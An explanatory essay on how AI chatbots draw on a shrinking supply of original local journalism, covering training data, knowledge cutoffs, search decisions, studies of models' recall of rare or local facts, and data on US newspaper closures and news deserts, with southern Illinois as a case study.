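# How Language Models Depend on a Shrinking Supply of Original Reporting

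## How news reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies train these models on enormous quantities of writing and offer them to the public as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask the chatbots about current events much as they would use a search engine. The companies send hardly anyone to council meetings or courtrooms, so most of what a chatbot can output about last week's events comes from information that a person, usually a journalist, found and published.

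One person in ten across 48 countries uses an AI chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7 percent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1 percent call a chatbot their main source. These weekly users most often ask follow-up questions about the news (42 percent), and 35 percent ask for the latest news. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports a much higher figure for Britain in its annual survey, *News Report 2026* (2026), with 21 percent of adults saying they use AI tools for news. But Ofcom asks about the past month, and its questions encourage people to count news they came across in passing, so it can count people whom the Reuters Institute does not. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported from the Reuters Institute's data that chatbot use for news was not rising in the UK or the US, with most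 of the growth coming from other countries.

### One vote and its copies

Suppose that on Tuesday, October 13, 2026, the board of a rural county votes five to two to close the county's only public clinic at the end of the year. A reporter from the weekly newspaper attends the meeting and records the vote. Afterwards, the finance director tells her in the corridor that the county never applied for a state grant that would have covered half the clinic's deficit. The paper publishes her story online the next morning.

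Her story is original reporting, meaning journalism in which a reporter puts a fact on record for the first time by attending an event, interviewing people or obtaining documents. The minutes the county will post in a few weeks will include the motion and the tally but not the grant.

Within days, a regional daily runs the story word for word under a syndication agreement, which lets one outlet republish another's work. A television station forty miles away rewrites it in six sentences. A resident posts the gist on Facebook. A volunteer adds a line to the county's Wikipedia entry, citing the daily, and a website that mass-produces automatic summaries publishes one of the television version. All of this is derived text, meaning that its authors got the fact from the weekly or from someone who had read it.

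A search for the clinic now turns up six pages, but they all rely on one reporter's account. If the reporter misheard the closing date, every page that gives a date probably repeats the error. The copies do make the fact harder to lose, since any one of the pages can preserve it if the other five disappear.

Original and derived text often appear in the same article. If the television station rings the chair of the board and she says the building is already up for sale, the sentence reporting this is original, though the rest of the article is a rewrite. Ofcom classifies organisations instead, which is easier to survey. It calls those that create news stories "sources" and those that help distribute them, such as search engines, social networks and AI tools, "intermediaries". By these definitions, 73 percent of British adults get news through intermediaries and 57 percent directly from publishers'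 own sites and apps. But the categories don't separate original from derived reporting in the clinic example, because the weekly that attended the meeting and the station that paraphrased the weekly would both be sources.

### Stored knowledge and the training cutoff

The vote can get from these pages into a chatbot's answer through training or through a web search at the moment of the question.

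A crawler, a program that automatically collects web pages, copies the weekly's story along with a vast number of other pages. The developer cleans this collection and trains the model on it. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real next fragment slightly more probable. The article is not stored as a document, but if the model has learned the fact about the clinic, its weights make the right words likely when somebody asks. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state in this way, without looking anything up.

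Developers disclose their training data only in outline. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), prepared under European Union rules for its model Claude Opus 5, puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It lists Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as well as licensed datasets and pages that Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, collected between March 2024 and July 2026. Asked for the most relevant websites, Anthropic gives categories: technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites. The summary names no news outlet. The collection may still include news, since the summary describes the crawler as covering most forms of publicly available online data, but the editor of the weekly could not find out from it whether her paper's story was included.

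Some copies of a news story are more likely than others to stay in the training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists deduplication, the removal of repeated text, among the steps it applies to public web datasets before training. Anthropic (2026) also lists deduplication in the model reports on its Transparency Hub. Deduplication is meant to remove pages like the regional daily's word-for-word copy. The television station's paraphrase and the Wikipedia line are more likely to stay in because their wording is different.

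Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer added no new training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, so that model was at least two months behind the news at release. A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all of its latest models, including the later Claude Fable 5.2. The clinic vote took place in October, so none of these models can have any trace of it in its weights, however many outlets copied the story.

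The model's weights may well hold older text about the clinic, including its address and opening hours. Without a search, the model could therefore give a complete and confident answer that was correct in the spring but no longer is.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Developers use the term grounding for basing an answer on retrieved documents that a reader can check. The models do not index the web themselves, as Kerche, Hafner and colleagues explain in *Web search in Latin America* (2026), a University of Oxford study of the news sources that AI assistants use. They often search through the interfaces of existing search engines, and can turn one question into several searches. The information in the answer therefore depends on which pages a search engine has crawled and which of them the assistant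 selects, as well as on the model.

A language model can learn about events after its training cutoff only through retrieval. Kerche and colleagues wanted to see assistants search, so they chose 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries from late April to late May 2025, after the cutoff of every model they tested.

An assistant with a search tool does not always use it. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about it, and ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." *Wired* attributed the error to the model's September 2024 cutoff. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is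 unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides whether to search.

Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so the companies use software to decide when to search. It judges from the wording and context of a question whether the model's stored knowledge is enough. The companies do not publish how it works. A spokesperson for Perplexity, whose assistant also got the Maduro news wrong, told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR took this to mean that the system had devoted less computation to the answer.

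The Tow Center's evidence is limited to one question asked twice, and by January 5 a search could find much more coverage. But there was already enough on the first morning to answer correctly. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make the mistake.

Anyone who got the wrong answer about Maduro could have corrected it from the front page of any newspaper, but the clinic isn't on any front page outside the county. A resident is also less likely to ask "Did the board vote to close the clinic?" than "Where can I get a flu shot near here?" The second question doesn't look like it's about news, so software that has to estimate whether a search is worthwhile may reasonably skip it.

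### Where the fact can be lost

Between the meeting room and the chatbot's answer there are four points at which the vote can drop out.

A fact may never be reported. If the weekly had closed the year before, no reporter would have been in the corridor with the finance director. The minutes would still give the tally, but the unclaimed grant would not be on any page. No later step could recover it, because there would be nothing to crawl or copy.

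The weekly can put the story behind a paywall, or ask AI companies' crawlers to keep out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may collect from a website. Crawlers obey it voluntarily. Copies of the story often remain available elsewhere. OpenAI writes that it takes steps to apply such opt-outs to public web datasets when the signals are available for the domains in them. But each domain is a single website's address, so if the weekly blocks OpenAI's crawler and the regional daily does not, the crawler can still collect the same words from the daily's site.

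The original may also reach the training data. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archives contain millions of paywalled articles and that AI developers have trained on them, according to a summary by the trade news site PPC Land. Common Crawl replied, "We do not scrape paywalled material." The dispute does not affect the copy on the daily's open website.

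A search may miss a report even when it is open to everyone. Searchable, a company that specialises in how visible websites are in AI answers, sent five AI assistants 30,000 prompts with local questions about 100 British towns and cities. Waugh reports in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (2026) that ChatGPT used council or government pages for 81.3 percent of questions and local news for 0.9 percent. The same article gives local papers 21.2 percent of citations in another breakdown without reconciling the two numbers, and Searchable benefits commercially when publishers worry about this. The exact share for local news is therefore uncertain, but the preference for official pages is large. In the clinic's case, that preference would produce an answer that gives the correct tally but omits the grant.

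Lastly, the answer may include the fact but leave out where it came from. This is normal when a model answers from stored knowledge, because training does not tie a fact in the weights to the page that supplied it. Retrieval makes a link possible, though the link may go to the automatic summary site. Earlier research reviewed by Kerche and colleagues found that language models cite sources indirectly, inconsistently or not at all. A resident who reads that the clinic is closing is then correctly informed, but she does not have the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. She cannot see that everything rests on one reporter's notes. Even with a good link, many people would not follow it. Across 27 markets, 9 percent of the Reuters Institute's respondents use chatbots for news, and 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a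 chatbot to the news source.

Users may not be able to tell whether a report on the grant was withheld or never written, since the chatbot has no information about the grant in either case. If the report was withheld, the weekly's editor can lift the block or sign a contract with an AI company, and the October 13 story becomes available as the reporter wrote it. If no reporter went, funding one next year would allow coverage of next year's votes, but this vote could be reconstructed only from the minutes and the memories of those present.

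Crawler blocking is easier to study than the loss of stories when newspapers close. A researcher can visit ten thousand news sites and count how many block crawlers, but nobody can count the stories a closed newspaper would have run. Estimates of that loss have to start from the number of newsrooms and reporters that are gone.

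## What models remember of local events

A new model whose training data includes the weekly's story about the clinic, the television station's paraphrase and the line on Wikipedia may still fail to state the tally. It is even less likely to produce the finance director's remark about the grant, which appears on fewer pages. Training on a fact does not guarantee that a model can output it later. Researchers call this ability recall and usually test it closed-book, meaning without web access. In their tests, models do better on subjects with more text about them, and most facts about a rural county appear in very little text.

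### Why repetition helps

Training on five hundred pages about a governor's resignation makes five hundred small shifts to a model's weights in roughly the same direction. A single story about a county clinic produces far fewer shifts, and training on billions of unrelated sentences can cancel them out. Deduplication probably widens the gap, because it removes syndicated copies of a local story but can keep fifty newsrooms' separate accounts of a national event.

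In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why models recall some facts and not others. A model has to represent far more facts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. When a question calls up one pattern, the overlapping patterns interfere with it. In this account, a fact's signal is stronger the more often the fact appears in training. The typical interference is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts, so larger models have less of it. The model gets a fact right when the signal is stronger than the interference, and a model with too few dimensions loses its rarest facts first.

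To test this, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from climate change, on which the OpenAlex catalogue holds about 1.2 million works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, on which it holds 32. An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real publications. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1. The main analysis used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (another word for weights), and fitted their scores to this formula:

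quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters. S is the number of catalogued works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve. The best fit has α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, values that make sense only if P is in billions.

With these values, a model of 70 billion parameters should score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works, 0.35 on one with ten thousand and 0.18 on one with a hundred. A model must be about twice as large to reach the same score on a topic with a tenth as much text.

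The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. Across the wider set, 37 of the 38 models did better on topics with more text. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between models that the formula omits, such as how their developers chose the training data. The scores of two models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23.

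Knowledge of rare topics improves slowly as models grow. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the test at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on dropout prevention. Their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion, still about twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

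Small models fabricate references. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, produced 215, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. The prompt may have contributed, because it demanded ten references and no commentary, so models had no accepted way to decline. If small models do the same with news, one asked about the clinic would give the vote and reasons typical of stories about rural clinics.

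It is unclear whether news follows the same curve, because references have a standard form and the important ones appear in thousands of bibliographies. S counts works on a whole topic. Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data, so they could not count how often a particular fact appeared in it or vary that frequency to test whether it caused the difference. Smith also co-founded SourceVerify. Smith's four co-authors checked the service against human raters, who agreed with it on 94.4 percent of 301 ratings. In every disagreement, SourceVerify had failed to confirm a real paper, so the check found no sign that it inflated the scores.

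Their evidence on citations comes closer to the case of a single repeated fact, because each citation puts the cited title in print again. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model recalled less famous papers, but even their titles had been repeated far more often than a county board's vote is ever likely to be.

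### Why a short burst of attention helps more than a long one

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) tested how well language models recall news events. They collected events from Wikipedia's general pages on the years 2021 to 2023 and from 32 pages that each cover one year in one country, such as "2022 in Nigeria". They then sampled 258 events, spread across regions of the world and levels of attention, from those with an identifiable start date and an article that drew at least 1,000 views in its first year.

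Each of 36 models received the event's name, type, place, month and year, with an instruction to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the event. Another model judged the responses and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the prompt. An event's score, which Li and Shi call its NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that recognised it.

Recognition rose with the logarithm of page views. In the least viewed tenth of events, which typically drew about 2,400 views in the first year, the average score was 0.61. In the most viewed tenth, with about 3.3 million views, it was 0.95. Li and Shi then split each event's total views into a peak (the views on its busiest day) and a duration (the total divided by the peak). An increase of one standard deviation in the log of the peak was associated with a rise of 0.127 in recognition, compared with 0.043 for duration.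 The peak alone explained 34 percent of the variation, and adding duration explained about 5 percent more.

Li and Shi suggest that outlets write most of the text naming an event when attention to it peaks, and that later readers add little. This is plausible, but page views count readers, and the explanation is about how much text was written. Li and Shi also tried to measure coverage directly with GDELT, a database that tracks news around the world. That measure gave usable figures for 118 events and explained only 9 percent of the variation in recognition. They attribute the weak result to the database search, which misses articles that do not use the event's exact name. Their data therefore better support a link between recall and attention than one between recall and the number of articles.

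Many local stories have no peak in readership. A clinic might lose a doctor one year and its evening hours the next, with a short item in the weekly paper each time. If the result carries over to local news, a model retains less from such a sequence than from one day of heavy coverage with the same total readership. But duration did matter for events with middling peaks, where the longest-lasting third scored 0.14 higher than the shortest-lasting third.

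The clinic vote could not have qualified for this test, because each of the 258 events had its own article on English Wikipedia and the clinic has one line in an article about the county. The score of 0.61 for the quietest events is therefore weak evidence about local news, most of which gets even less attention. Li and Shi also point out that an event can be enormous locally and still count as quiet in their data, because they measure attention from readers of English Wikipedia.

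Other results in the same paper suggest how a local fact can disappear even after it enters the training data. The website tuixue.online, which tracked appointments for US visas, had close to a million users at its peak, but only 39 percent of the models recognised it. Li and Shi attribute this to people telling each other what the site did without passing on its name. The phrase "the county clinic" has the same problem, since hundreds of counties have a clinic.

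In the other result, only about one model in ten, on average, recognised a person listed as an author of the report on DeepSeek-V3, a widely discussed AI model. Models trained after the report came out recognised these people more often than earlier models did (0.12 against 0.01). But recognition of people and things that were already well known rose by 0.35 between the same two groups, so the newer models were better at this test in general. A finance director named once in a single news story is even less likely to be recognised than those authors.

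### How much news the training data contain

Publishers often say that news makes up 0.44 percent of Common Crawl and 12.04 percent of OpenWebText2, a smaller collection of training data. Both figures come from a 2024 study by George Wukoson and Joey Fortuna, which Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers, has summarised. Wukoson was the lead AI attorney at Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable, and Fortuna was its chief technology officer. According to Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024), the company did the study partly to inform its talks with AI firms and had not yet signed a large licensing deal. Ziff Davis had an interest in showing that AI companies depend on publishers.

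The two figures count content from 15 large media groups rather than news as such. Wukoson and Fortuna chose the groups by their web traffic in August 2020. They include Condé Nast, so an article in *Vogue* counts, and Gannett and Advance, which own many local dailies. The selection left out publishers with a single title, so a story in an independently owned weekly would add nothing to either figure.

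The jump from 0.44 to 12.04 percent reflects the makeup of the second collection, OpenWebText2, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and other users voted up. This method favours outlets with a national audience. OpenWebText2 imitates the data OpenAI used for GPT-2, a 2019 model. Wukoson and Fortuna argue that these old collections still influence newer models, though they acknowledge that developers keep their current training data secret.

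*Organize the Web* (2025) gives a more direct count by sorting the pages of a large web corpus by type. News articles make up 9.0 percent of the corpus. Their share fell to 6.7 percent under one filter that developers use to select high-quality text, and to 3.9 percent under another. News that organisations publish about themselves is a separate category, which would probably include a county's press release. Its share fell from 3.4 percent to 2.6 percent under the first filter and 0.6 percent under the second.

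These results seem to contradict the Ziff Davis study, in which more selective collections contain more publisher content, but the selection methods differ. Reddit votes favour well-known outlets, while automatic quality filters score the text of each page, and much news scores poorly. Both methods could exclude a short report of a county board meeting.

*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), which covers more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots up to August 2023, reports that website home pages, news articles and blogs together account for over 65 percent of the documents. This larger figure is compatible with a news share of around 9 percent because home pages and blogs are so common.

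*Infini-News* (2026) indexes Common Crawl's separate news archive and counts 1.357 billion articles from about 103,000 domains between August 2016 and April 2026, an average of 11.6 million a month. The mix of outlets may have shifted since late 2023, when more publishers began to block crawlers.

None of these counts separates local from national news. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides the web addresses in three large training corpora and domain statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots. With these, a researcher could check which county newspapers were in the raw crawl and which remained after filtering. That would be more useful here than a percentage for all news, but no count can show how much a model's knowledge depends on that text. Other researchers have studied this dependence by removing news sites from the training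 data.

### Questions about 526 counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) is the most detailed test of local knowledge in the United States. Its 14,782 questions cover 526 counties in 49 states. Of these, 6,120 come from the census and similar official data, and cover 34 statistics for each of 180 counties, such as the average household size or the share of cropland that farmers fertilised. Another 4,000 come from local forums on Reddit, and the remaining 4,662 from articles that 313 local news outlets published between April 2020 and December 2021.

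OpenAI's o3 model wrote the news and Reddit questions from the source texts. A second model rejected questions that were vague, subjective or not specific to the county, and its decisions closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. One example question in o3's instructions was which consulting firm Athens hired to evaluate its zoning. Much as in the clinic case, somebody has to attend a meeting or read a contract to put the answer on record.

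Gao and colleagues count 13 models in their test, but only 11 are distinct, because two were run a second time with web search and counted again. A language model judged whether each non-numerical answer matched the correct one, and it agreed with human judges on 96 percent of a sample. Numerical answers had to be within 2 percent of the official figure, which is strict. If a county's average household has 2.56 people, an answer of 2.5 is wrong.

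| Model | Non-numerical, no search | Non-numerical, with search | Numerical, no search | Numerical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7% | not tested | 8.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | not tested | 7.5% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | not tested | 7.1% | not tested |
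| GPT-4o | 32.8% | not tested | 6.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 (five sizes) | 22.9–28.0% | not tested | 2.2–6.6% | not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Pro with search had the best score on non-numerical questions, 56.8 percent. GPT-4.1 with search had the best score on numerical questions, but it was only 15.5 percent, even though the answers came from public statistics.

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.3 points, from 52.5 to 56.8. The 13.6-point gain reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between Pro's score with search and the 43.2 scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. Gao and colleagues also report a gain of 5.3 points for Gemini on numerical questions, which again matches a comparison with Flash. Pro scored 12.8 percent on those questions both with and without search.

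The comparison for GPT-4.1 does use the same model with and without search. Search lowered its score by 11.4 points on non-numerical questions and raised it by 9.3 on numerical ones. With search, it answered 92.9 percent of the non-numerical questions, down from all of them, so refusals can explain at most 7.1 points of the loss. Gao and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they separate good local sources from poor ones, but did not examine which pages the search returned.

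The paper counts its questions by type of county but does not report accuracy that way, so its results don't show whether models know less about rural counties than urban ones. The census questions are spread evenly, with 2,040 each for urban, suburban and rural counties. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 8,662 questions from news and Reddit, of which 4,783 are about urban counties and only 1,753 about rural ones. This probably reflects how much local text was available. The paper also gives no separate accuracy for the news questions, so the non-numerical scores combine facts from newspapers and Reddit.

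Some of those Reddit facts were too recent for the older models. The threads run from January 2024 to March 2025, and the tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so no amount of local coverage could have helped it with a thread from the following winter. The news articles are all from 2020 and 2021, early enough for every model to have trained on them.

Size made little difference in the Qwen family. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 27.5 percent on non-numerical questions and the 235-billion-parameter version scored 27.3 percent. This doesn't fit well with the formula from Smith and colleagues, in which larger models recall more. One possible reason is that the larger version uses only part of its weights for each word. Smith and colleagues found that models with this design do worse than their total size would predict. Another is that many of the answers may never have been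 in Qwen's training data, in which case a larger model has nothing more to recall.

Gao and colleagues argue instead that the design of current models is unsuited to facts about particular places, especially numbers, and that a lack of training data is not the main problem. Their experiment can't settle this, because they did not measure how often any of the answers appeared in training text. Rarity could explain much of the same pattern. A county's median income may appear in only a few tables, next to similar numbers for three thousand other counties.

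Every question in the benchmark also came from a published statistic, article or Reddit thread. If a county has no newspaper, nobody can write questions from the stories a newspaper there would have published.

### Tests from 2026

The models in that benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer ones. Several tests from 2026 cover newer models, recent news or other countries, but none repeats the county questions.

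*LiveNewsBench* (2026) measures how well models search the web, using questions about recent news. Its approved outlets are mostly national and international, such as the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, Fox News and the BBC, so the test barely measures how well models find county news.

*CARTE* (2026) tests what models know about France, region by region. The models did better on national questions and on the region around Paris than on the rest of the country. The order of the regions was much the same for French-specific, European and general multilingual models. According to *CARTE*, this points to a shared cause in the training data rather than quirks of a few models. Models trained mainly on French text had no systematic advantage on regional vocabulary over general models of the same size, which suggests that regional French is scarce in both kinds of training data.

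*NaijaFacts* (2026), a set of questions about Nigeria, finds the same gap between narrative and numerical questions across Africa that Gao and colleagues found in American counties. It also tests whether models answer wrongly because they lack a fact or because they cannot retrieve it in the language of the question, in part by having them answer in English. Missing knowledge mattered more than language.

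Newer models with search do not clearly close the gap. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with and without web search on neighbourhoods in five cities. Search significantly reduced the rate of invented answers in only two cities. A measure of gaps in coverage showed no improvement and was significantly worse in three. The neighbourhoods with the most invented answers were largely the same with and without search (r = 0.88), and the match was even closer for gaps in coverage (r = 0.93).

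The paper links these differences to the social and economic profile of each neighbourhood. Part of the reason may be that few people write about some neighbourhoods, which leaves little text for training and little for a search to find later. Comparing the two versions of GPT-6 Luna cannot show whether this is the case or whether good pages existed and the search missed them.

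## The decline of local reporting and what goes unrecorded

A chatbot may have little information about a place because nobody reports from there, and the number of such places in the United States is growing. In its annual count in October 2026, Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism listed 238 "news deserts", or counties with no locally based source of news. That is about one in thirteen US counties, and 26 more than a year before. According to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), this was the largest annual rise in at least five years of records.

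Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, nearly three a week. Illinois lost 30 and Iowa, the next hardest-hit state, lost 15. Small papers already had thin margins. The price of newsprint then rose nearly 18 percent in a year, while analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall by about 5 percent. Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) also reports a 50 percent drop in traffic to local papers' websites.

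The pace of closures may not have changed much. Medill's *State of Local News Report* (Metzger, 2025) gave 148 papers lost to closures and mergers in the previous year, or 2.8 a week. The newer figure of 170 closures over fourteen months also comes to about 2.8 a week, though the pace did pick up if that figure leaves out mergers. But the number of news deserts rose by only six in the earlier year. The difference seems to come from where the papers closed. In 2025 another 1,525 counties had a single news source, usually a weekly, and any of them would become a news desert if it lost that source.

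### How Medill counts

Medill calls a county a news desert if it has no locally based source of professional news that meets basic community needs. For the 2025 report, Metzger's team compiled lists of newspapers from state press associations and industry databases. Where they could, they read several editions of each paper to see whether it covered public meetings, such as those of school boards. They left out advertising sheets, monthly and biweekly publications, and some local editions with little news about the county.

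To be included in Medill's database, digital networks had to publish original local stories. Patch, the largest, had more than 11,000 local sites, too many to read, so Medill's team wrote a program to collect the ten latest stories from each. A site counted if at least two were original reports from the past month. The database lists only 535 Patch sites, and almost all of the rest carried newsletters compiled from other sources. Copying all 11,000 sites would therefore yield few facts that nobody had published before.

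Metzger's report gives 212 news deserts for 2025, but Medill's web introduction, the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), gives 213. The 2026 rise of 26 is measured from 212. Medill also added commercial television to its database in 2026, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). If a television newsroom can now keep a county off the list, the rise under the old rules would have been larger than 26.

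A bigger weakness is that an outlet with one reporter counts the same as an outlet with fifty. The country lost almost 40 percent of its newspapers between 2005 and 2025 but more than three-quarters of its newspaper jobs. The average surviving paper therefore has at most about two-fifths as many staff as the average paper had in 2005. *The Southern Illinoisan*, a regional daily, is an extreme case. Its new owner, Paxton Media Group, laid off the entire news staff in 2023, according to NPR Illinois' *The Southern Illinoisan was sold* (2023). A count of newspapers would show no loss because the paper survived, but it now has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

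The count can also make a county look worse off than it is. Public radio and television signals reach 82 percent of news deserts, and a station two counties away may sometimes send a reporter.

### Counting reporters instead of newspapers

The Local Journalist Index measures staffing. Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public policies to support local journalism, produces it with Muck Rack, a company with a large database of journalists. Rebuild Local News announced the June 2026 edition in *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis*.

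The index counts local journalist equivalents, a unit similar to a full-time post. Muck Rack calculates it from how often a journalist publishes, for what kind of outlet and about which area. The calculation adjusts for part-time contributors, opinion writers and people who write for several outlets, so three occasional columnists should not count as three reporters. The announcement does not give the weight of each factor.

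The 2026 average is 7.8 equivalents per 100,000 residents, or about one for every 12,800 people, compared with roughly 40 per 100,000 in 2002. The 2025 figure was 8.2, but the two organisations changed their method in 2026, so the small drop from 2025 means little. About 70 percent of counties, with 209 million residents, fall below the average and are labelled "severely undercovered" in the index.

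This label is relative to the average, so if every county lost half its reporters, the same 70 percent would still be labeled severely undercovered. A small county can also score well with hardly any staff. A county with 10,000 residents and one full-time reporter scores 10, which is above average, although that reporter cannot attend county board and school board meetings held on the same evening.

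The index also suggests which subjects go unreported. Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News took 4.2 million articles from the first three months of 2026 and kept the 181,949 they could tie to a particular place. In 77 percent of counties, they found no education story that mentioned a local community by name. The share without local stories was 76 percent for health, 77 percent for the environment and 82 percent for transport. In counties with fewer than five journalist equivalents per 100,000 residents, nearly one local article in five is about crime or justice, a share roughly 50 percent higher than in counties with more journalists. These figures cover a single quarter, so they cannot show the order in which subjects disappeared from any county's news.

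The reported shares of counties without coverage are probably too high. In 2025 Medill found at least one news outlet in 93 percent of counties, and its researchers check whether newspapers cover public meetings. Few such papers would go three months without a story about a local school. More likely, Muck Rack's database lacks many small weeklies, or its filter discarded stories that did not clearly name a place. AI companies' crawlers may well miss some of the same stories.

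### Where start-ups open

Digital start-ups might replace the newspapers that close. About 300 local outlets have opened in five years, 75 of them in the past year. Tim Franklin, who founded Medill's Local News Initiative, told the journalism institute Poynter in 2025 that start-ups used to fail about as often as they opened each year, but that more were now opening than failing.

Still, 75 openings make up for fewer than half of the closures, and most start-ups open elsewhere. In the 2025 report, more than 90 percent of digital-only sites were in metropolitan counties, while almost 80 percent of news deserts were in predominantly rural ones. Median household income in news deserts was $61,595, compared with $77,719 nationally, and on average, fewer than half of their residents could get the fastest broadband. A site that depends on subscriptions or local advertising has fewer potential customers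 in such a county. Grants could make up the difference, but Metzger found that they also go mostly to urban areas.

### Southern Illinois

Medill's October article describes a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism, from Alexander County in the west to Edwards County in the east. Both counties were already among the state's five news deserts in 2024, according to NPR Illinois (2024). Alexander County had lost the *Citizen*, a Cairo weekly that by the end had one journalist, who wrote the stories, took the photographs and laid out the pages. Issac Smith, a former editor, described the loss in the Medill Local News Initiative's *All the News That's Missing in Cairo* (2024): "There's no conduit now; there's no megaphone."

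In June 2026 Paddock Publications closed at least 13 of its 20 Illinois newspapers, as Medill established from public notices in the Medill Local News Initiative's *Paddock closes at least 13 Illinois newspapers, adding five new news deserts* (2026). Gallatin, Hamilton, Johnson, Pulaski and Saline counties became news deserts. All five lie between Alexander and Edwards. (The October article puts the whole stretch at five counties, but these five and the two at the ends already make seven.)

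Subscribers to the closed papers will receive Paddock newspapers from neighbouring counties instead. Paddock told readers in Nokomis, farther north, that the paper in nearby Pana would keep covering them. Some news from these places will still appear, but a reporter in the next county has less reason to attend their routine board meetings. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work at *The Southern Illinoisan*, said of places like Alexander County that "no one's getting there routinely".

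Parker now teaches at Southern Illinois University, whose journalism school is a partner in a new non-profit newsroom, Southern Illinois Source. The newsroom launched in October 2026, after the Illinois Press Foundation received a $100,000 grant for it. It employs students alongside professionals.

### What still leaves a written record

Public offices in these counties still produce records, and some of those records reach the web. What they put online varies, but the usual division is roughly this:

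| Subject | What officials usually record | What usually takes a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| County board | Motions and votes | What members say outside the meeting, and options that never came to a vote |
| Schools | Budgets and test results | Why a principal left |
| Crime | Police press releases and court files | Whether the police account is right |
| Local elections | Results | How the candidates answered questions |
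| Floods | River levels | What became of the farms |

The last row has a real example. A photograph in *Southern Illinois Source injects hope into dragging downstate news landscape* (Quick, 2026) shows Parker on a barge that a 2019 flood stranded in Alexander County. She went there in 2024 to report on farming and flooding. River gauges had recorded the water, but someone had to visit to report on what it left behind.

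The table may also explain why coverage of crime lasts better than coverage of other subjects. The police write up crimes and send the reports to newsrooms, so a paper with hardly any staff can still publish them. One German reporter told Cifliku and Heuer that this routine involved rewording a press release and looking for pictures, and added, "that is not really journalism!"

Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany between June and August 2025. Germany's local press is stronger than America's, but its number of local newsrooms is also slowly falling. The journalists said that local data are often incomplete or not public, and that government offices do not put full details online. To get those details, the journalists wait for a release or ask someone directly. One complained that officials supplied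 election statistics so late that newsrooms had little time to check them. Three reasoned that if Google could not find information, an AI system probably could not either. Others said that AI "cannot go into a room full of corrupted politicians".

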